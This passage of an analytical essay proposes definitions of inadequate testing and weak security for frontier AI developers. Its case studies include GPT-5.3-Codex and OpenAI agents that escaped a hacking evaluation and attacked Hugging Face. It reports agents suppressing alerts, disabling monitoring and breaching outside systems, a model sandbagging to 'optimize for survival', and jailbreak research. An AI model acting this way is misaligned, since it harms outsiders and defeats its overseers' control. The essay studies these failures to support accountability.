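According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), two outside testing firms, Apollo Research and Irregular, each evaluated a "near-final, representative version" of the coding model, which was released in February 2026. But the red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) who tested OpenAI's filter for hacking requests used the company's earlier GPT-5.2 models. OpenAI acknowledges that a newer model could change some results, though probably not by much. That is plausible because the filter is separate from the model, but readers can't verify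 it.

A sensible rule would let experts run their slow tests on a late checkpoint, provided the company runs its quick automated tests on both that checkpoint and the final version. If the final version scored noticeably higher, the experts would have to repeat their tests. OpenAI's safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), already distinguishes automated "scalable evaluations" from expert "deep dives", so this rule would not require a new kind of test.

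### How hard to try

A test run with too little effort may miss an ability that a model has. Researchers call drawing out such abilities elicitation. In its framework, OpenAI commits to approximating what a determined attacker could extract, using the highest settings, the best available supporting software and a version of the model that almost never refuses. It also treats the result of any single round as a lower bound on what the model can do.

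Refusals alone can make a model look less capable than it is. On one test of biology laboratory knowledge, GPT-5.2-Thinking refused or gave a deliberately safe answer 30% of the time, and its score dipped. OpenAI therefore counts such answers as successes when it decides whether a model has crossed a danger threshold.

The supporting software can also affect a model's score. Irregular found that GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded at 86% of its simulated network attacks, while the older GPT-5.2-Thinking succeeded at 100%. But GPT-5.3-Codex ran in OpenAI's Codex software, and GPT-5.2-Thinking ran in Irregular's own. The newer model may have scored lower because it was worse at these attacks or because its software was less suitable.

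Requiring a minimum number of testing days would not ensure an adequate evaluation, because results also depend on the testers' skill. OpenAI's red-teamers spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks, which are methods of getting round a model's safeguards on many different requests, and found six complete ones. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, developed one in about ten hours. That jailbreak worked on roughly 78% of a set of forbidden hacking requests, with up to 200 attempts per request. The two exercises had different rules, but OpenAI also observed that its more skilled red-teaming groups succeeded faster, while less skilled ones spent longer and found nothing.

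A better rule is to keep testing until more effort stops raising the score. For example, the company could decide in advance to stop once two more days of work with better tools add less than two percentage points (invented figures). The company in the invented launch would break this rule, because its model's score was still rising on the ninth day.

Strong elicitation makes containment more important, because the model under test no longer refuses harmful requests. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November 2026, alleges that OpenAI deliberately removes safeguards while experimenting with its models, and that its agents attacked the AI hosting platform Hugging Face in July after OpenAI tested them in a flawed environment. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a challenge that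 every major AI lab has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Removing refusals for a test is good practice and should count as careless only when containment is inadequate.

### When to test, and who should do it

A lenient definition would require tests before public release, and a strict one would require them before staff start using the model for ordinary work. OpenAI's experience in 2026 supports the strict rule, though it also shows that tests done before staff use can miss failures. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how OpenAI gave some staff access to a model trained for long-running tasks. They saw new kinds of failure that the pre-deployment evaluations had missed, so OpenAI paused access and used what it had learned to build new evaluations.

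The model was evidently risky to use before OpenAI had better tests, but OpenAI learned what to test for by using it. A ban on all internal use until testing is complete would therefore prevent some useful discoveries. The strict definition should allow a small, closely monitored trial once the model has passed the automated tests, and require the full set of tests before wider use.

Companies currently have a lot of discretion over whether to use outside testers. OpenAI commits to independent capability testing only if it decides that a launch warrants deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible". It has good reason to keep some flexibility, since few organisations can do this work. But a strict definition should require an outside tester when a low score would excuse a company from an expensive safeguard, because that is when the company has the most to gain from a weak test.

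The tester must also be free to publish unfavourable findings. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, they can receive model checkpoints, source code and training data, depending on what each assessment needs. Under Apollo's terms, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. thezvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman pledged in September. Apollo's terms seem good enough for an adequate evaluation, because Apollo can tell readers when a restriction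 has limited its conclusions.

### Strict and lenient definitions

An unpublished test shouldn't count as a skipped one. Treating it that way would push companies to publish, but it would also give a careful, secretive company the same verdict as one that tested nothing. Some details are also dangerous to publish. OpenAI, for example, withholds parts of its internal report on safeguards because they could help attackers. Both definitions below therefore treat failing to report as a separate fault.

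| Field | Lenient version | Strict version |
|---|---|---|
| Who | A frontier developer, for any model more capable overall than those it has already released | A frontier developer, for every new model |
| Trigger | A decision to release the model publicly | A decision to release the model or use it for ordinary work inside the company, whichever comes first |
| Required act | Test for each severe risk in the company's own framework, using a late checkpoint and the product's normal tools | Test for cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and mass manipulation, with refusals removed, until more effort stops raising the score; repeat automated tests on the final version; use an outside tester where a low score would excuse the company from a safeguard |
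| Deadline | Before public release | Before ordinary internal use, with a public report by release day |
| Permitted exceptions | The company judges the model no more dangerous than one it has tested, or assumes the model is dangerous and applies the safeguards | The company publishes evidence that the model is no more dangerous than one it has tested, or assumes the model is dangerous and applies the safeguards |
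| Evidence | Any dated record that the company shows the assessor | A public report giving the versions, dates, methods, testers and results |

The strict version takes its list of risks from METR's draft rather than from the company's own framework. Under both versions, a company can skip a test if it assumes the worst result and takes the precautions that result would require.

### GPT-4.1

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 without a system card. The company said the model beat some of its existing models on certain tests, especially programming tests. A spokesperson explained that GPT-4.1 "is not a frontier model", according to a TechCrunch report quoted by AllSides (2025).

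CyberScoop reported that SplxAI, an outside company that tests AI systems for security weaknesses, soon tested GPT-4.1 and found it three times more likely than its predecessor to bypass safeguards and allow intentional misuse. Some other safety scores were available when the model reached ChatGPT. According to VentureBeat, it scored only 0.23 on StrongReject, an academic test of resistance to jailbreaks, but 0.96 on jailbreak prompts that people had written. These results concern how easily users can misuse the model. They don't show whether it could help someone build a weapon or break into a network.

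The current version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is dated 15 April, the day after the launch, so it can't establish whether the company broke a promise. OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini describes their release as the first under that version. The newer version covers "every frontier model" that OpenAI plans to release, so whether it applies can depend on whether a model is labeled "frontier". In unclear cases, the company decides whether its own duty applies, through an internal group of OpenAI leaders called the Safety Advisory Group.

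Under the lenient definition, OpenAI didn't have to run new tests if GPT-4.1 was below the frontier. That may well have been the case, since a model can be better at programming without being more dangerous than OpenAI's stronger models. Under the strict definition, OpenAI should have published evidence by 14 April that the model was below the frontier. A short comparison with a model it had already tested would have taken very little work. The public record supports a finding that OpenAI didn't report dangerous-capability tests at launch, but it doesn't establish that the company ran none.

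### GPT-5.3-Codex

The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex is harder to judge because OpenAI published a detailed system card. The company rated the model "High" for cybersecurity, its first launch with that rating. OpenAI wasn't certain the rating was warranted, but the model had crossed the warning thresholds on all three of the company's main hacking tests.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards against misalignment (a model acting on aims its developer didn't intend) for large-scale internal deployment of models rated High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI didn't appear to have put those safeguards in place, and so had broken both its framework and SB 53 (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

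OpenAI denies this and told Nolan it was confident it had complied with the law. It says the framework's wording is ambiguous and was meant to require these safeguards only for models that also have long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. GPT-5.3-Codex didn't show that ability in proxy tests, which measure related abilities, and OpenAI's internal experts agreed that the model lacked it.

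The Midas Project has the better argument on the wording. The list of required safeguards contains no condition about autonomy. OpenAI's reading has some basis, because a neighbouring column describing the risks that the safeguards address mentions a danger that arises "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. But a reader checking what a High rating requires would look at the list of requirements. OpenAI also published its clarification in the system card for the disputed launch, too late for anyone to have relied on it beforehand. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the documents didn't look ambiguous to him.

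The choice of reading may matter less than it seems, because the quality of the evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked autonomy is central on either one. The framework lists a model's inability to act autonomously among the arguments OpenAI can use to show it is protected against misalignment. So even on the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI could have tried to meet the requirement with good evidence that the model lacked autonomy.

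The evidence on whether the model could work autonomously over long periods was mixed. The model solved none of the challenges in an Irregular test that requires planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks. But the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw it still making progress on difficult hacking tasks after tens of hours. OpenAI wrote that the hacking results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", but admitted that it had no robust tests of long-range autonomy and had to rely on proxies. The Midas Project argues that OpenAI therefore can't prove the model lacked this ability, and that a less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

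OpenAI handled its uncertainty about the two abilities in opposite ways. It couldn't rule out dangerous hacking ability, so it assumed the model had that ability. It had no robust way to measure autonomy, but it concluded that the model lacked it and that the extra safeguards were unnecessary. A careful developer could have a reason for this difference, such as stronger expert evidence on autonomy, but the system card doesn't give one. This looks like an inadequate evaluation. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* lists the episode under "Evading the rules", which suggests an intention that the public evidence doesn't establish.

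The California Attorney General's Office declined to confirm or deny any investigation when Nolan asked in February. The table below applies the two definitions to the evaluations in both launches. It does not assess whether OpenAI violated SB 53, which depends on how a court would read the framework.

| Evaluation | Lenient verdict | Strict verdict |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, dangerous capabilities | No new tests required, if the model was below the frontier | Unreported at launch; no public evidence of testing |
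| GPT-5.3-Codex, hacking | Adequate | Tested and reported on time, but the card doesn't show whether tests came before ordinary internal use |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, long-range autonomy | Adequate, because OpenAI used proxy tests and expert judgement | Tested badly |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, mass manipulation | Not required, because OpenAI's framework leaves it out | No evidence of testing in the system card |

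The verdict on manipulation shows a weakness of the strict definition. Few people would use a coding model to run a propaganda campaign, so a reasonable developer might spend its testing time on other tests. The strict definition lets the company explain this choice by comparing the model with one it has already tested for manipulation, but a company that hasn't tested one can't make that comparison.

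### What developers now promise

Several companies' policies leave out basic parts of the definition. Twelve companies had published safety frameworks by December 2025. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), nine covered when or how often to test, and seven covered the need to bring out a model's full capabilities. The policies from xAI, Cohere and NVIDIA covered neither.

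Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the second version of its policy, contains some of the most useful promises for an assessor. For each frontier release, Meta promises to publish a report describing the elicitation methods, the time and resources spent, and the access that internal and external testers received. With those details, an assessor could judge the hypothetical nine-day test without seeing the company's internal records. Meta typically tests a model before adding safety measures, and it also promises a preliminary assessment before it tries a more capable model on a limited share of its users.

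The gaps are mostly about which tests Meta will run and by when. Meta says it has no fixed set of evaluations and chooses them according to the model's abilities and the latest research. This makes outdated tests easier to replace, but an outsider can't list in advance which tests Meta must run. Its reports are due "in a timely manner", which could mean the day of release or a month later. It will send the authorities summaries of the risks from internal use "as appropriate", but doesn't promise to publish them.

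OpenAI's framework tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. In 2025 the company moved nuclear and radiological risks to a list of research topics and removed persuasion, saying it would handle that through its usage rules and investigations of misuse. It promises to publish test results only for "major deployments". OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* states that risk assessment "may take place" throughout a model's life, which permits early testing without requiring it.

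These promises are changing. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI was preparing a new Preparedness Framework in August 2026. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out containment measures for research, alignment tests and close monitoring for internal use, and protection against misuse after release.

### When a completed test is worthless

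A company could satisfy the strict definition and still learn nothing. One reason is saturation, which happens when models score so well on a test that it can no longer distinguish a strong model from a stronger one. OpenAI introduced harder tests of forbidden content because its earlier ones had become relatively saturated. A test can also fail to measure progress for other reasons. GPT-5.3-Codex only matched its predecessor on a set of professional hacking puzzles, but its pass rate on realistic network attacks rose from 53% to 80%, an improvement OpenAI would have missed if it had run only the puzzles.

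A saturated test is harmless if the company responds to a high score by assuming that the model is dangerous. OpenAI does this in biology, treating GPT-5.3-Codex as High and applying the corresponding safeguards. An uninformative test becomes a problem when a company uses it to show that a model is safe.

Models may also recognise a test and deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Apollo Research found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes did this on questions about subjects such as biology and chemistry. In some cases, the model's written reasoning referred to "optimizing for survival" by avoiding restrictions on its deployment. Apollo didn't find that this happened often enough to invalidate OpenAI's results, but sandbagging does make a low score harder to trust. OpenAI says that if a model can and does sandbag, the company will either find a way to overcome this or use a cautious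 upper estimate of the model's ability.

It would help if the strict definition also required the company to write down, before running a test, which score would change its decision. If no score would, the test doesn't count. The company should also check that the test can detect the dangerous ability by running it on a model that staff have trained to have that ability. They could train a second copy to hide the ability and see whether their methods still reveal it. These checks would catch many worthless tests, although a model might hide an ability in ways that nobody thought to train.

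A developer can be negligent for relying on a test it already had reason to know was uninformative, but not for failing to solve a scientific problem that nobody has solved. In July 2026, OpenAI's evaluations missed the failures of its long-running model. That alone didn't show carelessness, and the company responded by pausing access and building new tests. If OpenAI later cleared a similar model using only the old tests, an assessor should treat that model as inadequately tested, regardless of how many evaluations the system card listed.

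## Defining weak security

A developer has separate security duties to stop outsiders from stealing its model weights and to keep a model it is testing from reaching systems outside the test. A company could guard its weights very well and still leave a test network connected to the internet, so a single verdict on its "security" would not show which duty it had failed.

The two failures also leave different evidence. A thief who copies the weights leaves the originals in place, so the company may never notice, and it can't get the copy back. When a model breaks out of a test, the company can usually stop it by shutting it down. By then the model may have harmed people outside the company, but the victims' records help to show what happened.

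### Theft of model weights

Someone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's filters and retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests. How much protection is reasonable depends on who might try to steal the weights. The RAND Corporation's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) proposes five security levels, each defined by the strongest attacker that a developer at that level could probably stop.

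| Level | Attacker the developer could probably stop | Rough scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Crime syndicates, and insiders such as a disgruntled employee | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
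| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

Nevo and colleagues thought that level 5 was not yet achievable and would probably require help from governments. Developers have committed to weaker security. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* recommended level 2 for models that could give serious help with weapons or cyberattacks, and levels 3 and 4 for models that could greatly speed up or automate AI research. In May 2025, Anthropic began applying a standard close to level 3, designed to stop criminal groups and most other non-state attackers, but not the most capable states.

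An assessor who relies on competitors' best practice would ask which security level a rival with a similar model had reached. Outsiders can rarely tell, partly because companies have good reason to keep the details of their defences secret. Saying that a company has reached a level also means predicting how an attack would turn out, and a lack of known thefts doesn't prove that prediction right, since the best thieves are the least likely to be noticed.

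The surest way to check a developer's security is to hire people to try to steal the weights. Testing level 3 this way would take about ten skilled people several months, which a frontier developer can easily afford. A full test of level 4 would take 100 people a year, and even they would lack some of a state's powers, such as intercepting communications. Nobody can realistically test level 5. A company that claims level 3 should therefore be able to show that an outside team tried to copy the weights and failed, while evidence for higher levels will come mostly from inspecting the defences.

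Without such a test, an outsider can still check whether the company has named the attackers it means to stop, whether and when an independent firm confirmed that it can stop them, and how many employees can copy the weights. A promise of "industry-leading security" does not specify an attacker, so no evidence could show that the company had broken it.

### Checking containment

Containment is easier to assess, because much of the evidence consists of dates. The five main indicators are whether someone tested the isolation beforehand, whether anyone watched the model's activity live, and how quickly the company detected a breach, shut down the model, and told the victims.

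The isolation test should involve a serious attempt to escape, using a model at least as good at hacking as the one staff are about to evaluate. The company should repeat the test after any breach or major repair. Monitoring counts as live only if an alert reaches someone with the authority to stop the run. Logs that staff read a month later are useful to investigators but come too late to prevent harm.

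The model must also be unable to interfere with the monitoring. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that agents deployed internally could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to California's complaint against the company, as described in Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). An agent is a model that takes a series of actions by itself, such as running programs and reading the results.

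The three intervals need fixed starting points, or a company could choose ones that make its response look faster. Time to detection should run from the moment the model first reached an outside system, even if nobody noticed at the time. Time to shutdown should run from the first alert, and time to notification from the first evidence that someone outside the company was affected.

A company with no monitoring might never detect a breach, so its record would show no slow responses. An assessor can address this by holding drills in which someone stages a harmless imitation of an escape, without warning the staff on duty, and times how long they take to notice it and stop the run. Drills also produce evidence before anybody gets hurt.

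### The Hugging Face incident

The best-documented containment failure happened at OpenAI in July 2026. The company was using ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks, to test how well two models could find and exploit software flaws. One was GPT-5.6 Sol. The other was an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, and never intended to release.

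OpenAI had switched off the filters that block dangerous hacking requests in its products because it wanted to measure the models' full ability. It also ran the tests without the standing instructions that its products give a model, and without a second model that reviews risky actions. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that restoring the product's instructions and software could cut attempts to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. Leaving out instructions to stay within bounds is therefore harder to justify than turning off the filters, though OpenAI made this measurement only after the incident.

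The choice of tasks made matters worse. The 898 tasks included 198 that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved, and ExploitGym's creators had said that some might be impossible. The models rarely gave up, and 93% of the tasks they later discussed with each other came from those 198. Very hard tasks are useful in an evaluation because they show when a new model has improved. But a team that gives a persistent model an impossible task and a lot of time should expect it to try things nobody had planned for.

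The most important missing safeguard was a chain-of-thought monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI already ran such monitors on most of its internal coding use and on many training runs, but not on these evaluations. OpenAI says that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate may be generous, because staff had since used lessons from the incident to make the monitors better at detecting such behaviour.

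Agents in OpenAI's research environment first gained unintended internet access on 26 May, according to the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August. An internal team noticed some of this activity at about that time. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to agents in an ExploitGym run that were exchanging messages through an internal service. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

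The same service failed on 4 July, and responders found the next day that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took it offline, removed the credentials the agents had used and blocked the flaw they had exploited. It reported the flaw to the software's maker on 6 July, and OpenAI resumed the hacking evaluations on 7 July. OpenAI says the leaders handling the incident didn't yet appreciate that agents had been communicating with each other, or what that meant.

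On 8 July, agents left the test environment and reached the public internet again. They first got into Hugging Face's systems on 11 July, and the intrusion continued until 13 July. They ran code on 41 of the company's server processes and downloaded four private code repositories. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) describes an investigation by METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research, which found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged some 70,000 messages and that about 700 of them took part in the attack.

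Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) made the attack public on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials. The two companies then realised they were investigating the same incident. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its involvement on 21 July.

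Other accounts differ on some of these dates. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, which draws on a talk by OpenAI staff, puts OpenAI's first contact with Hugging Face on 16 July rather than 17 July. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports that Hugging Face counted 17,600 actions over four and a half days, while California's complaint says the attack lasted about two and a half. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Hugging Face later corrected its figure for the duration.

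A more important disagreement is over who discovered the breach. The California Attorney General says OpenAI claims it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it. According to OpenAI's chronology, its own alert came first, and the exchange with Hugging Face then revealed where the agents had been. In both versions, OpenAI didn't know about the intrusion while it was happening.

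The table applies the five indicators to OpenAI's own dates.

| Indicator | OpenAI's record | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation tested beforehand | OpenAI says it had tested and validated the environment, but gives no date or method; its report mentions no new test of the isolation after the breach found on 5 July | Partly met |
| Activity watched live | Security tools were running, but the chain-of-thought monitors didn't cover these evaluations | Inadequate |
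| Time to detection | About eleven and a half days from the internet access on 8 July; just over eight days from the first intrusion at Hugging Face | Very slow |
| Time to shutdown | Five and a half hours from the alert to the first stopped runs; new runs fully blocked by 20 July | Slow for agents that work this fast, but same-day |
| Time to notification | Hugging Face contacted on the day OpenAI found its credentials | Prompt, but seven days after the intrusion ended |

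OpenAI's main failure was its delay in noticing the incident, so an assessor who looked only at what happened after the alert would rate the company fairly well. Hugging Face, the victim, bore much of the burden. Its security team had to make sense of more than 17,000 recorded events without knowing where they came from. When the team tried to use leading AI models to help, the models' safety filters blocked part of the analysis, according to The Record.

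The result also depends on when the count starts. The alert that finally led OpenAI to stop the evaluations came 54 days after 26 May, when agents first had unintended internet access. That figure is harsher than the one in the table and arguably unfair, because an internal team had seen part of the problem in May and responders had blocked one route in July. Those episodes were closer to failures to act than failures to detect.

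### Whether OpenAI was careless

The decision to resume testing on 7 July is the most open to criticism. Two days earlier, responders had learned that agents could take over a service inside an environment that was supposed to contain them. OpenAI already had monitors that could read the agents' reasoning. Extending them to one set of evaluations would have required some computing power and perhaps a few days' delay, which is little compared with the harm that a hundred or more uncontrolled hacking agents could do.

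A developer isn't careless merely because it failed to predict a particular software bug, so OpenAI can reasonably reply that it fixed the flaw it knew about and that the agents escaped the second time through flaws nobody had known about. But courts generally ask whether a careful person would have foreseen the general kind of harm, not the exact way it came about. ExploitGym measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software, so a company running it should expect a strong model to find a weakness in the test environment, and should have a second barrier or an alert for when it does.

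CyberScoop reports that OpenAI concluded the Hugging Face incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security. That may explain the incident, since OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for tampering with systems they should not have touched. But it is weaker as a defence, because containment exists for models that may misbehave, and a developer should especially plan for misbehaviour when running a hacking test with the usual safeguards off.

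Based on the public record, resuming the tests without live monitoring of the agents looks careless. Internal records could weaken that judgment, for example by showing that staff had tried to extend the monitors to these evaluations and found that they didn't work. They could also strengthen it by showing that a manager had refused a request for the monitors.

OpenAI described the earlier signs in two documents published on 26 August. Its technical report says that some of them "could have triggered an earlier response", while its blog post says "should have". OpenAI concedes only in the blog post that a careful company would have acted sooner. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports more bluntly that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI qualifies both of its statements with the phrase "with the benefit of hindsight",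 and an assessor should take that seriously, because the signs look clearer now that everyone knows what followed.

The incident also shows where the two security duties overlap. On 19 July, agents gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's research infrastructure and read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. OpenAI describes no theft of model weights, but it afterwards moved the research model's weights to restricted storage, removed copies from their original locations and began replacing the keys that protected them.

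A model under test might steal as well as escape. RAND's scale rates attackers by headcount, time and budget, so about 1,200 agents working together for a few days don't fit neatly into any of its categories. A company that claims level 3 should say whether its defences would also hold against its own models.

### California's complaint

California opened an investigation in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Attorney General Rob Bonta sued on 16 November, claiming that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance and that the company broke California's Unfair Competition Law. The suit doesn't include a negligence claim, but its central allegations are about carelessness.

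The California Attorney General alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew were dangerous, and did so in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI had assured the public it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight. According to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*, the state says OpenAI kept testing more powerful models despite evidence that its security measures couldn't reliably contain them.

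OpenAI's report supports parts of this. The company knew the models were good at hacking, because it was measuring that ability, and it accepts that its monitoring had gaps. It is less clear whether the company knew that the environment was flawed. Some employees had seen agents get out in May, but the people who restarted the tests in July apparently hadn't made the connection. The conduct would look reckless rather than negligent only if the state proved that managers understood the danger and went ahead.

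According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, the state says OpenAI admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, more than it had disclosed publicly. The complaint puts the number disclosed at 28, according to Focal News' *California Sues OpenAI, Alleging 80+ Agent Escapes and Breaches at Government Agencies* (2026). IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that the 80 are cases the company reported, not confirmed cyberattacks.

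Nobody can compare two developers' counts of "loss of control" incidents until both use the same definition, because the term could mean anything from an agent opening a forbidden web page to a break-in at another company. The count also depends on how hard a company looks. After July, OpenAI searched millions of records of its models' past behaviour. A developer that never searched would report no incidents but might have had more. The gap between the incidents OpenAI found and those it disclosed is better evidence, at least for incidents that affected outsiders, because those people needed to know.

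The state also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling its investigation (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). Bonta's office says the full extent of the problem is unknown because OpenAI hasn't answered its detailed questions (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*). OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the office and will continue to. The state wants a court to order changes to the company's practices, the surrender of profits, and penalties of $2,500 per violation for each defendant. No court has ruled on these allegations.

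### The reply that every lab has this problem

According to the Associated Press, OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that every major lab has identified the same challenge. He also pointed to the steps the company had taken since July, including its published reports and stronger safeguards.

Those later steps are weak evidence of whether the July decision was careless. They can't undo a careless decision, and an assessor shouldn't treat them as an admission of one. American courts generally don't let a plaintiff use a defendant's later repairs to prove negligence, because allowing this would discourage repairs. Assessors have reason to be cautious too, since treating later security improvements as proof of carelessness would discourage developers from making them.

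The remark about other labs is a defence based on custom, and it is open to Judge Hand's objection in *The T.J. Hooper* that a whole trade can take too little care. It also conflates what labs knew with what they did. If every lab knew that its models might misbehave, then OpenAI knew it too, which makes the danger more foreseeable and hurts its case. It would help OpenAI if every lab ran hacking tests without monitoring the agents' reasoning, but that isn't in Pusateri's statement. Even if it were true, OpenAI was using these monitors elsewhere in its business, so it could hardly argue that they were impractical.

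His complaint that California has singled out OpenAI is reasonable as a criticism of enforcement. If several companies made the same mistake, a state that sues only one of them should explain why. But a company that made the mistake is still at fault even if the others weren't sued, and an assessor can apply the same indicators to all of them.

Other developers have had similar failures. NPR reports that Anthropic and Meta have both said their AI systems hacked into places they shouldn't have. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). One of the models had made a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September, according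 to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026).

These disclosures support OpenAI's claim that the problem is widespread. They came too late to have warned OpenAI in early July, so they are weak evidence of what it should have foreseen then. But any developer that has run a hacking test since August has had ample public warning.

Misconfiguration makes negligence easier to establish in some ways. At OpenAI, the agents had to defeat controls that staff had put in place. In a misconfigured test, a control that staff are relying on isn't working as they think, and a simple check will often reveal this. For example, an engineer can try to open an outside website from the test machine before the first run. The burden of that precaution is a few minutes' work, so applying Hand's formula hardly requires numbers. At least one of Anthropic's breaches also went undisclosed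 for three months or more, which raises the same questions about detection as the Hugging Face incident.

The amount of damage shouldn't decide which company was more careless. The attack on Hugging Face was far larger than any of Anthropic's reported breaches. But a model that reaches the internet through an open connection may do little harm because it happens to be weak, or because its task gives it no reason to go further. An assessor comparing the two companies would need to know who set up each of Anthropic's tests, what checks they made and when someone first noticed the error.

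### Who owed the care

Several parties could have prevented or limited the harm at Hugging Face. OpenAI ran the test. Another company made the flawed software that OpenAI relied on for containment. Some Hugging Face users had left their credentials exposed online, where the agents found and used them. Hugging Face had flaws in its systems, and afterwards it improved its alerting so that serious alerts would reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

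In *Carroll Towing*, the court considered whether a barge's owner shared the blame for its loss because the bargee had gone ashore. Hugging Face's own security may likewise have fallen short, and a court dividing the cost could take that into account. That wouldn't excuse OpenAI, because Hugging Face had no way of knowing that the test was taking place, while OpenAI chose the models, removed their safeguards and decided when to resume.

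Contractors make the question harder. Irregular, for example, has run one of OpenAI's models in its own software, and other developers can buy similar services. In a hypothetical case, a developer sends a contractor a model with its refusals removed, and the contractor forgets to disconnect the test machines from the internet. The contractor controlled the network and should have checked it, but the developer knew more about what the model could do and chose to hand over a version without refusals.

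Under American law, a company usually isn't liable for an independent contractor's carelessness, but courts make exceptions, notably for inherently dangerous work. A hacking test on a frontier model with its safeguards off is a good candidate for that exception. Before sending the model, the developer should have to confirm that someone has tested the isolation of the contractor's network, and the contractor should be responsible for that network. Otherwise a developer could escape its duty by moving its riskiest tests to a smaller company, which might also be unable to pay for the damage.

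The following definitions keep the two duties apart.

| Field | Theft of weights | Containment |
|---|---|---|
| Who | The developer, and anyone it allows to hold a copy | The developer for every test of its model, and a contractor for any network it runs |
| Trigger | Training of a frontier model begins | Staff or a contractor prepare a test in which a model with reduced safeguards can run code |
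| Required act | Name the RAND level that the defences are meant to reach, justify it by what the model can do, and have an outside team attempt a theft | Test the isolation, monitor the agents live, give someone on duty the power to stop them, and warn anyone affected |
| Deadline | Before the model reaches the capability that calls for that level, and every year afterwards | Test the isolation before the first run and again after any breach; pause within 30 minutes of a serious alert unless staff show that it is false; warn victims within a day of the first evidence |
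| Permitted exceptions | The developer has already published the weights | The model has no route to any shared or outside system, and an independent tester has confirmed it |
| Evidence | A dated statement from the outside team, giving the level tested and the result | Test records, alert logs, results of drills, and copies of the warnings sent |

Some of the deadlines in the table are judgment calls. The 30-minute limit comes from a rule OpenAI announced in August 2026. Under that rule, responders to the most severe alerts are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Applying the rule to the events of July would be unfair, because no developer was known to follow it then. In later tests, a rival that allows its staff much longer should have to explain why.

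## Defining a rushed release

A company should respond to a security alert as fast as it can, but a fast launch often looks careless. The number of days between finishing a model and releasing it is a poor way to define a rushed release, even though it is easy to count, because companies can do the same testing at very different speeds.

### Why speed alone is a poor indicator

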